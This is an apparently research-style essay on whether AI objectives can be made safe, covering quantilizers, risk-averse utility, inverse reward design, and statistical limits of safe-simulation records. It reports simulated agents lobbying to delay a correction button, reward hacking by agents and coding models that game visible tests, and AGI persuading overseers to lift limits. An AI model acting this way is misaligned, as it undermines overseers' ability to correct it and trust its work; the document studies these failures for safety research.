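A quantilizer ranks the actions that people take by the written utility function and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the resulting limit on any action $a$:

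$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

$D(a)$ is the probability that a human demonstrator takes the action, and $Q_q(a)$ is the probability that the quantilizer takes it. If one trader in a million would crash the market and $q$ is 0.01, the quantilizer crashes it with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. Few designs provide their own $\varepsilon$ in this way. But the limit applies to each choice separately, so an agent that makes 10,000 independent choices of this kind could have a 63% chance of causing at least one crash. The risk does not build up this way if "action" means a whole course of conduct, because the agent then chooses only once.

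The matching guarantee on performance holds when the things left out of the utility function can make an action much worse than it looks, but not much better. If they can make an action arbitrarily better or worse than it looks, only pure imitation has a guarantee. Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with flawed reward functions. In all three, quantilizers did better than agents trained to maximise the flawed reward, but they did clearly better than plain imitation in only one.

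*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from. In practice it would come from a model trained to imitate people, and Cohen and colleagues found a weakness in relying on such a model. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The agent was not a quantilizer, but it had a fixed limit on how far it could depart from a language model that imitates human text. It learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing back and an empty reply earned a middling score. Human teachers hardly ever behave like this, but an imitator that has seen limited data can't rule it out, so the agent could stay silent within the limit. Cohen and colleagues prove that a cleverer agent could wait for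 an unprecedented event and then pursue its reward almost without restraint. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, though nobody yet knows how to compute one efficiently. Forethought, a research organisation that favours a different safeguard, also regards training a quantilizer as an open problem.

### Aversion to risk in resources

Forethought's safeguard accepts that an AI may turn out to have bad goals and aims to make rebellion a poor way of pursuing them. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, recommend training AIs towards constant absolute risk aversion, which means this utility function for wealth $w$:

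$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

Utility approaches 1 but never exceeds it, however rich the AI becomes, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly extra wealth stops mattering. With $\alpha = 0.01$ per dollar, a 50% chance of winning $100 is worth about $38 to the AI, and a 50% chance of winning $10 million only about $69.

Suppose such an AI thinks that rebellion has a 50% chance of bringing it vast wealth and otherwise leaves it with nothing. The expected utility of rebelling is 0.5. People offer it $x$ dollars to cooperate, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will pay. It cooperates if $0.51 \times (1 - e^{-0.01x})$ exceeds 0.5, which happens once $x$ reaches about $394. An AI that valued every dollar equally would cooperate only if offered more than about 98% of what it could gain by rebelling.

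The arrangement fails if the AI thinks success is more likely than payment, and Thornley and MacAskill concede that an extremely powerful AI may well think so. Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because with a much larger $\alpha$ the AI would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394. Thornley and MacAskill also advise against combining this utility function with the goal of maximising human welfare, because the AI might try to drive humanity extinct to guard against a tiny chance of an even worse fate. Hibbard's preferred objective is close to welfare maximisation, so adding risk aversion to it as a precaution could increase the danger.

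Developers can train on small gambles but not on a real chance to take over the world, so risk aversion learned from the first has to carry over to the second. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on descriptions of a risk-averse character. When they changed the format of the test questions, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose the intended option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the original format. For the two Gemma models, training on the original format worked as well as character training or better. One Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to check for the right degree of caution. As an unintended side effect, all four models also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly.

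### Objectives learned from people

Designers can leave the agent unsure of what people want instead of trying to specify it. Suppose an agent thinks its plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected utility of 7 − 3 = 4. If it waits, and people switch it off whenever the plan is bad, the expected utility is 7. The agent therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch.

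That reason disappears if the agent is certain its plan is good, because it then gains nothing by waiting. An agent can be certain and wrong if the possibilities it considers don't include the true objective. Turner and colleagues note that a 2016 design of this kind depends on a correct mathematical description of the form human reward functions take.

Hibbard chooses statistically learned values, which bring a danger he calls corrupting the reward generator. An agent that scores well when people are satisfied can raise its score by changing the people. Suppose people now rate an ordinary future at 0.6 and a drugged one at 0.1, but would all rate their lives at 1 if the agent drugged the water supply. An agent that uses the later ratings would drug the water. Hibbard's remedy is a utility function that judges outcomes at one time by the values of people at another, so an agent that uses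 today's ratings would not drug it.

The remedy does not help with values that the agent never learned. Cohen and colleagues cite a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that when resources are limited, maximising some of the things people care about can be arbitrarily bad for the rest. An agent that had learned about health and wealth but not privacy could give up all privacy for a small gain in health. People reveal some values only when they are about to lose something, so records of ordinary life may contain little evidence of those values. Even so, Hibbard's candidate has the advantage that better data can improve it.

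### The argument that no useful objective is risk-free

None of these candidates is both useful and free of risk, and a short argument suggests that no other candidate will be:

1. A useful objective leads its agent to affect the world.
2. Nobody can be certain what all the effects will be.
3. Some of the effects that nobody can rule out are grave.

If all three premises hold, the probability of serious harm is above zero for every useful objective.

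The premise about usefulness seems to hold even for agents that only supply information. π₆ takes no action except its report, and a program that writes mathematical proofs for a computer to check has even less contact with the world. But a report is useful because people act on it, and some of them may use it to do harm. If designers defined harm to exclude whatever people do with the information, such an agent might count as risk-free, but the new definition would not reduce the harm to victims.

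The premise about uncertainty is false in closed worlds. Designers can know every effect of a chess program's moves on the board and prove things about those effects. Proofs about effects beyond the board depend on a description of the world, which can be wrong, as Intel's engineers found. Hibbard's mathematics supports the premise. His prior gives some probability to every program, and evidence rules out a program only if it could not have produced the history. A program that fits the past but predicts a catastrophe next year therefore always keeps some probability. Because π₆ passes on only the most probable program, a simulation could show no chance of disaster merely because the others were left out.

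Designers can reduce the risk of grave effects by limiting what the agent is able to do. A small coffee robot, for example, could injure a pet but couldn't devastate a city. This works well for narrow machines, but an AGI is general by definition, and people have done grave harm with even ordinary human abilities. An AGI might also persuade the people overseeing it to remove the limits.

Another objection is that leaving an AGI switched off also has risks. Suppose people face a 5% chance of a deadly pandemic, and an AGI would cut this to 2% while adding a 1% chance of some other disaster. The total risk would fall to about 3%, so using the AGI would be safer than leaving it off, even though its objective is not risk-free.

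The most practical reply is to accept the conclusion and aim only for a risk that is low enough. Nobody builds risk-free bridges or aircraft. Engineers agree on an acceptable probability of failure, usually about one in a billion per flight hour for catastrophic failures of airliners. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) observes that people tolerate a one-in-ten chance of ordinary bad events but keep the chance of most devastating events below 1%. It also proves that, under certain conditions, an event that is extremely unlikely when a human demonstrator acts remains unlikely when an imitator acts instead, so an imitator could roughly match the human standard.

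Low risk is a reasonable target, and Hibbard asks for nothing stricter. But the comparison with bridges understates the risk of AGI. Engineers have long records of how steel and engines fail, and an AGI might search for ways around its safety margins, which a bridge does not do. Humanity also survives a bridge collapse and can build the next bridge better, but it might not survive an AGI failure. The greater the possible harm, the lower the acceptable probability of failure should be. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of human extinction is an expected loss of 80 million lives. At one in a billion the expected loss is eight lives, but the designers would need a way to establish that the probability was that small.

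## Comparing candidate objectives by their simulated behaviour

Nobody can run Hibbard's full test, but a small version is feasible. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulated a car factory controlled by an AI and compared reward functions that differ in a single number. Together, the runs shown in the paper take less than two seconds on one processor core.

### Tuning a reward in a simulated car factory

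In each time step the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones, and the factory operates for 25 steps. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. People like petrol cars at first, then discover their disadvantages and press a button, after which the agent loses 2 for each petrol car. If the agent does not interfere, they press it at the end of step 6. The rewards are like profit margins, and the button is like a law against selling petrol cars.

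The agent can also build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby. One step of lobbying moves the button press earlier or later by $L$ steps. Holtman calls $L$ the lobbying power, and it reflects the agent's intelligence, any loopholes in the rules against lobbying, and how well people and their institutions resist. The agent plans perfectly because it predicts the future by running a copy of the simulated world.

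This agent obeys the button but lobbies to delay the press. At a lobbying power of 0.6, it lobbies for twelve steps, and the button is pressed at the end of step 14.

One remedy is to increase the reward for electric cars after the button press, so that the agent loses less from the press. Holtman tried seven values of this reward, $r$, with a lobbying power of 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.9.

| Reward $r$ per electric car after the press | What the agent does |
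|---|---|
| 0.5 | Lobbies for a later press from step 1 |
| 1.0 | Lobbies for a later press from step 2 |
| 1.5 | Lobbies for a later press from step 4 |
| 2.0 | Does not lobby |
| 2.5 | Lobbies for an earlier press in steps 4 and 5 |
| 3.0 | Lobbies for an earlier press from step 1 |
| 3.5 | Lobbies for an earlier press from step 1 |

A reward of 2 works because ten electric cars after the press then earn as much as ten petrol cars before it, so the agent gains nothing by changing the date of the press. A reward of 2.5, chosen as a safety margin, would lead the agent to campaign for the ban.

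### How lobbying power changes the result

A short calculation shows how close to 2 the reward has to be. One step of lobbying costs the agent one petrol car, worth 2. It moves the press by $L$ steps, and each of those steps is worth 20 with petrol cars before the press or $10r$ with electric cars after it. Lobbying therefore pays when

$$10 \, L \, |2 - r| > 2$$

The agent leaves the button alone only if $r$ is within $0.2/L$ of 2.

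| Lobbying power $L$ | Largest safe distance from 2 | Safe values of $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 1.67 to 2.33 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.80 to 2.20 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.90 to 2.10 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 1.96 to 2.04 |

This rule is an approximation that does not appear in Holtman's paper. It ignores discounting and the fact that the simulated press always comes at the end of a whole step. Because of the whole steps, Holtman's agent lobbies once even at a power of 0.1, when $r$ is 1. By the rule, it would gain 1 and lose 2. But in the simulator, moving the press from 6 to 6.1 delays it to the end of step 7, so the agent gains a full extra step of petrol cars, worth 5.3 after discounting, and loses only 1.2. With both details included, the safe values run from about 1.78 to 2.47 at a power of 0.6, and from about 1.95 to 2.05 at a power of 5. The range is less symmetrical than under the rule, but it still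 shrinks sharply as power increases.

A value that passes with a weak agent can therefore fail with a stronger one. Designers who tried $r = 1.9$ at a power of 0.6 would see no lobbying and might deploy an agent with that value. At a power of 3, with the same value, each step of lobbying would gain the agent about 3 and lose it 2, so it would start to lobby.

Only $r = 2$ is safe at every power. Designers can work this out in the toy world because they know what a petrol car is worth to the agent. In a real factory, profit margins change, and the right value of $r$ would change with them. Holtman points out that people cannot wait until the button is pressed to choose $r$, because the agent would then lobby to influence that choice. Holtman's solution is a safety layer that makes the agent calculate the compensation itself when the button is pressed.

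A simple count of bad actions, such as lobbying, can also make a stronger agent look safer. With $r$ at 1, the agent lobbies in twelve of the 25 steps at a power of 0.6. At a power of 5 it lobbies in only four, giving up 4 cars out of 250, and people never get to press the button.

### Asking people to judge hypothetical behaviour

Holtman's agent had only five possible actions, two of which were lobbying, so the problem was easy to find. In a richer world designers might not know where to look. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, described a method that searches for informative behaviour and asks a person to judge it before the agent acts. They call it ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization. A trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions, such as one trip by the coffee robot. The method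 works as follows:

1. A world model learns from recorded trajectories, which in these experiments came mostly from random actions.
2. A program uses the world model to compose new, hypothetical trajectories.
3. A person labels each step of these trajectories as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels. Their average prediction, with a fixed score for each label, serves as the reward function.
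5. The program composes new trajectories using the improved reward function, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. Only then does an agent start to act on the learned reward.

The program looks for four kinds of trajectory:

- those on which the networks disagree most, since a label there is likely to change their predictions;
- those with the highest predicted reward, which expose behaviour that the reward function wrongly scores as good;
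- those with the lowest predicted reward, which supply examples of danger that ordinary data may lack;
- those least like the trajectories that the person has already labelled.

The trajectories with the highest predicted reward come closest to Hibbard's test, because they show the behaviour that the current objective favours. If the learned reward function wrongly gave a high reward to driving over the cat, the person would probably see the robot do it and could correct the mistake.

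A program that looked only for informative trajectories might produce impossible ones that nobody could judge. ReQueST therefore chooses the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J(\tau)$ measures how well the trajectory fits one of the four descriptions, $p(\tau)$ is how probable the world model considers it, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of realism. Suppose one trajectory has $J = 5$ and a probability of 1 in 1,000, and another has $J = 3$ and a probability of 1 in 10. With $\lambda = 0$ the program shows the improbable one. With $\lambda = 1$ the totals are about −1.9 and 0.7, so it shows the realistic one.

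In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square and avoid a trap near the opposite corner. During training it started by the goal and rarely went near the trap, but in the final test it started at the far corner and had to get around it. ReQueST could generate queries about any position, including the trap. Its reward function recognised 100% of the unsafe states, and the final agent never entered one. Two comparison methods generated queries only about trajectories that an agent had produced in the training world. They recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

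Reddy and colleagues designed this task so that the comparison methods would perform poorly, and their "users" were programs that labelled every step correctly. ReQueST also outperformed those methods in a car-racing video game, where the training and test worlds were alike. The best setting there allowed only trajectories that were possible under the world model, whereas the navigation task needed $\lambda = 0$. Designers would have to choose $\lambda$ without knowing how much the real world will differ from their data.

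Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tried ReQueST with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). The agent moved around a three-dimensional arena collecting apples, and in one version it could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the world model, and judging the hypothetical trajectories took only another 10 hours. The agent collected two of the three apples on average. Training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe acts than standard reinforcement learning, and nearly all of those were mistakes contractors made while exploring.

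The learned reward still had a loophole. The contractors gave higher scores for being closer to an apple, so the best strategy would have been to walk up to one and stand there. Rahtz and colleagues noticed this and manually added a bonus for making an apple disappear. Human judgement of simulated behaviour had reduced the need to write a reward function but not removed it.

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) present DROPJ, a direct successor to ReQueST, in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. They object that composing trajectories, as ReQueST does, takes a lot of computation and keeps the user in a long cycle of questions. In DROPJ, a person instead drives a car inside the learned simulator for a few minutes, deliberately making some mistakes. The person then compares pairs of short clips from these drives, saying which is better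 and whether safety was the reason.

The reasons affect how strongly the reward function learns from each comparison. If clips A and B have total rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, the model predicts that the person will prefer A with probability

$$\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

Kazantzidis and colleagues give the example of a target probability of 0.75 for an ordinary preference and 1 for a preference based on safety. A gap of about 1.1 between the rewards produces a probability of 0.75, but no finite gap produces 1, so training keeps lowering the unsafe clip's reward.

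With real users, DROPJ needed much less computing than other ways of producing clips. The stated reasons could make the final driving considerably safer, though they sometimes reduced performance or another aspect of safety. For testing an objective, ReQueST has the advantage of searching for behaviour that its own reward function overrates, while DROPJ depends on the driver to think of the relevant mistakes. A person who easily thinks of driving onto the grass might not think of lobbying to delay a ban.

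*RLHS* (2025) applies a related idea to chatbots that advise people on decisions. If users rate the advice immediately, a chatbot can earn high ratings by making a poor choice sound good. In *RLHS*, the evaluator, a person or another language model, sees a simulated outcome of the decision before rating the advice. This removes some of the reward for misleading the user, as long as the simulated outcome is realistic.

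### Treating the written reward as evidence

Asking people about hypothetical behaviour helps only with the situations the questions cover. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers what an agent should do when it meets something its designers never thought of. In the paper's example, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt to grass. Her test world contains no lava, so she does not mention it. A robot that takes her reward function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

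Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants. It assumes that she probably chose a reward function that produces good behaviour, by her own standards, in the world where she tested it:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\big(\beta \, w^{*} \cdot \tilde{\phi}\big)$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ lists the weights that Alice wrote for features such as dirt and grass, and $w^*$ lists the weights that would express what she wants. $\tilde{M}$ is her test world, and $\tilde{\phi}$ is how much of each feature the robot meets there when it follows her written reward. $\beta$ measures how good a designer she is. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each possible $w^*$.

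The robot never meets lava in Alice's test world, so the entry for lava in $\tilde{\phi}$ is zero and every possible weight on lava fits her choice equally well. Suppose the robot considers weights of −20, 0 and 20 equally likely. Reaching the target is worth 10 and each step subtracts 1. The short route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, and the long route takes eight steps and has no lava.

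| Route | Lava weight −20 | Lava weight 0 | Lava weight 20 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −14 | 6 | 26 | 6 | −14 |
| Long | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that maximised the average reward would still drive through the lava, so uncertainty alone does not make it cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the route with the best worst case, which is the long route.

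"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in small grid worlds. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the harder versions, the robot could not recognise lava and had only 50 raw measurements for each square. A robot using the paper's method still entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. Both did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier had no category for lava and sometimes labelled it as target.

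This caution also has a drawback, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. The method works only if the true reward, or something close to it, is among the candidates, and the experiments used only rewards that were weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allowed the true reward to take other forms, but it still needs a way to calculate which rewards are probable.

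Inverse reward design suggests that designers following Hibbard's proposal should record the worlds in which they tested an objective along with the objective itself. Every value of $r$ in the car factory's safe range produces the same behaviour at a lobbying power of 0.6, so the designers' choice of 1.9 is weak evidence of what they would want from an agent with a power of 5. At that power, an agent that treated 1.9 as final would lobby, while one that took the test conditions into account could ask the designers what they want.

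Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, also plan for the worst case, but start from a different assumption. They suppose that the written and true rewards have a known correlation $c$ when an existing reference policy is acting. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) Their agent then maximises the lowest true reward consistent with that correlation. With both rewards scaled so that their standard deviation under the reference policy is 1, the improvement in true reward is at least

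$$c \, G - \sqrt{1 - c^2} \, \sqrt{D - G^2}$$

$G$ is the new policy's gain in written reward, and $D$ measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy. If $c = 0.8$, $G = 1$ and $D = 2$, the true reward rises by at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If the agent makes the same gain through much more unusual behaviour, with $D = 5$, the bound falls to 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the agent could be doing harm.

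In five simulated environments, this approach gave better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy. The guarantee applies only if the new policy does nothing but what the reference policy sometimes does. For any other behaviour, the correlation provides no information, and the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. A more capable agent is more likely to find such behaviour.

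### Rewards that fail as agents become more capable

Holtman could set the value of lobbying power by hand. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for the same effect in agents that learn. They wrote nine flawed reward functions for simulations of traffic, a COVID epidemic, diabetes treatment and a video game, trained agents of different sizes on each, and measured the results with the reward they considered correct. In five of the nine cases, larger agents scored worse on the correct reward, and in four of those the behaviour changed suddenly at a certain size.

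The clearest example concerns cars joining a motorway from a side road. The correct reward favours short journeys, but the agent's reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small agents let their cars merge. Larger ones learned to raise the average speed by stopping their own cars on the side road. Suppose 20 cars are driving at 30 metres per second, and one merging car would slow everyone to 28. If the merging car stops instead, the average speed is higher, at 600/21 or about 28.6, even though the people in that car never arrive.

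A designer who tested this reward only with small agents would have approved it, and the trend among those agents would not have revealed the coming change. The flawed reward also seemed reasonable in theory. In most of Pan and colleagues' cases, the flawed and correct rewards were positively correlated even while agents exploited the difference. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing them with a trusted one, but on at least one task each detector performed close to or worse than guessing.

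Some of the five failures were relatively mild. In the diabetes simulation, larger agents reduced the patient's medical risk as intended, but failed by using more insulin, which made the treatment more expensive. In the four cases that were not failures, increasing the agent's size did no harm. Greater capability made a flawed reward more dangerous in some cases, and only testing at several levels of capability could identify them.

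Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that the problem becomes general for sufficiently capable agents. They study fixed objectives that score only outcomes, whether written by hand or learned from human feedback. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that knows its environment and optimises such an objective will produce a catastrophe unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions. One of their examples is a coding agent for an electricity grid. If it made random changes, probably none would ever be accepted, but a very capable agent could find ways to score well that its designers had not ruled out.

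The proof does not show at what level of capability a particular objective becomes dangerous, and a real agent may never optimise its objective so thoroughly. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. A simulation could help find that amount.

Evidence from language models is mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents visible tests to pass, then checked their programs with hidden ones. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden test scores was smaller for stronger models, but even the strongest had one. *EvilGenie* (2025) likewise found that more capable reasoning models from Anthropic cheated less on programming problems.

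Other results point the opposite way. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five recent models text-based games with built-in opportunities to cheat. Most cheated more as the games became harder. Telling the models to obey the rules reduced the cheating but did not stop it, and models that remembered earlier games tended to keep cheating once they had started. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained agents on a visible reward in small grid worlds and measured safety separately. The visible reward rose reliably, but safety did not improve and sometimes got worse.

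Reinforcement learning may affect how often a model exploits loopholes more than general ability does. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a related model trained with much more reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that cites the two rates, considers them suggestive for one family of models and warns against inferring a general effect of scale from such comparisons. Models from different developers differ in training and instructions as well as ability.

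These findings can fit together. A stronger model can solve a given task honestly, so it has less need to cheat, but people also give stronger models harder tasks. Holtman's and Pan's agents differ because they pursue the flawed reward itself, so they use any extra ability to raise it. Designers should therefore compare candidate objectives at increasing levels of both task difficulty and agent capability, including levels beyond those they plan to deploy. They should also retrain the agent on each candidate objective at every level, since Pan's larger agents learned behaviour that the smaller ones never showed.

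If an objective passes only up to some level of capability, the designers could deploy it with a limit on the agent's capability. The limit would have to hold for as long as the agent operates. An AGI running the car factory might learn from experience how to persuade people, and its lobbying power could rise from 0.6 to 3 without anyone changing its objective.

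## What a series of safe simulations can prove

Suppose a candidate objective has caused no serious harm in any simulation, and the simulated agent was as capable as the real one. Suppose also that the simulator is perfect, so each run is a fair sample of what the agent would do in the real world. Real simulators contain errors, but even with a perfect one, designers could draw only limited conclusions from a finite number of runs.

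### The bound from a clean record

Let $p$ be the probability of serious harm in one run. If the runs are independent, the probability of no serious harm in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. An objective that causes serious harm in an average of one run per thousand has a 37% chance of causing none in a thousand runs, and a 5% chance of causing none in three thousand.

Designers who want 95% confidence rule out every value of $p$ that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is

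$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate in comparable episodes could still be as high as 0.03%. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take three billion runs without a failure, or 95 years at one run per second.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the exact formula to reinforcement learning agents, and calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence.

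The bound applies only to episodes comparable to the simulated runs. If each run covers one city for one year, the bound is on the chance of a serious failure in one city in one year. An AGI that runs the water supply of 1,000 cities for ten years goes through 10,000 such episodes. At a failure rate of 0.03% per episode, it would have a 95% chance of at least one serious failure if the episodes were independent. A shared cause could also make many cities fail at once.

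### Lessons from aircraft software

Software engineers faced this problem long before it arose for AGI. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical systems on civil aircraft fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

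They ask what someone who knows nothing else about a program should believe after it has run for a time $t_0$ without failing. Under their way of representing ignorance, the probability that it runs for a further time $t$ without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A program that has worked for 1,000 hours has an even chance of working for another 1,000 and about a 9% chance of working for another 10,000. It would have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing to have an even chance of working for another billion.

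Finding and fixing faults does not get around this. As engineers removed faults from one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later ones take longer to find and removing them helps less. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

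The same applies to designers who adjust a reward function after every bad simulation. If they change the reward for electric cars in Holtman's factory because one run went badly, the clean runs before the change are evidence about the old reward, so the designers would have to start counting again.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the expected wait for one failure is 1.14 million years with one copy being tested, or 114 years with 10,000.

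Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. This exception might apply to simulations of an AGI, because a computer may be able to simulate a year in much less than a year. But they add that slower systems usually do more computing for each input. An AGI that made one important decision a day would probably do a lot of computing for each decision, and the simulation would have to reproduce all of it.

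*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reports that computers had become cheap enough for very extensive simulated testing, and that doubts had shifted to the testing equipment and the "oracle", meaning whatever decides if a test result is correct. In Hibbard's proposal, the oracle is the combination of statistics and human viewers that recognises serious harm. If it misses half of all harmful runs at random, a clean record of 10,000 runs is consistent with a harmful-run rate of up to 0.06%, instead of 0.03%. If it never recognises some kind of harm, the record puts no limit on how often that kind occurs.

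### Adding what designers already know

Testers rarely start from complete ignorance. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) discuss a new contrast agent for medical scans. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the first 167 patients given the new one had no reactions. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's risk. Winkler and colleagues instead start from the belief that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one. After the same 167 patients, their upper limit is 0.11% and their average estimate is 0.022%.

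For an AGI, nobody has a record of similar products to start from. A prior that merely expresses ignorance can't replace one, because the standard choices give different results when no failure has occurred. With the 167 patients, Winkler and colleagues get upper limits from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on which "uninformative" prior they use.

They also warn that using the upper limit is not always the cautious choice. If the AGI that would reduce the risk of a deadly pandemic from 5% to 2% has passed 100 simulations, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 3% for its risk of causing some other disaster. The total is then about 5%, so turning the AGI on looks no better than leaving it off. With a prior that treats every possible disaster rate as equally likely, the average estimate of that risk is about 1%, and the total is about 3%. Someone who wants to minimise expected deaths should use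 the average, provided they can defend the prior.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

When harm is very rare, a series of safe simulations gives almost no information about how rare it is. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that ordinary sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate such small probabilities better.

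*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking a single answer to each request can miss harmful behavior. The paper tested five language models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when sampled 10,000 times per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

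They then estimated such probabilities with importance sampling. The idea is to sample from an altered model $q$ that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $k$ sampled answers, $h(x_i)$ is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, and $p(x_i)$ and $q(x_i)$ are its probabilities under the original and altered models. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered one gives the same answer once in five. In 500 samples, the altered model produces about 100 harmful answers, while the original would probably produce none. Each harmful answer is weighted by $p(x_i)/q(x_i)$, which is 1/2,000, so the estimate is 100/2,000/500, or one in 10,000.

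Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling requires. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one request may be a poor guide to the next.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trained the altered model instead of steering it, and estimated events as rare as one in a billion. On GPT-2, an older model, 95% of repeated estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. The largest model they used has 2.6 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They also note that if the altered model finds one way of causing the event but misses a more common one, most estimates will be too low, and the samples may not reveal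 the error.

Designers can also break a rare event into stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a method that multiplies the conditional probabilities of successive stages. If an event requires nine stages, each with a 10% chance given the one before, its probability is one in a billion, but designers can estimate each 10% chance with a few hundred runs.

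For a harm that takes several steps, the calculation depends on what happens after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with $k$ steps, each of which succeeds with a small probability $p$. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing within $B$ attempts at single steps is about $Bp^k$. If it keeps the steps it has completed, the chance is about $(Bp)^k/k!$. With four steps, 100 attempts and $p = 0.001$, the chance is about one in ten billion if the agent starts over after each failure and about four in a million if it keeps its progress.

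If each of the four steps has ten clean tests, the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts when failures erase all progress, but for only 10 when they erase none. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate these limits at 97.5% confidence. An AGI that gathers money or computing power would probably keep much of it after a setback, so the limit of 10 may be more relevant.

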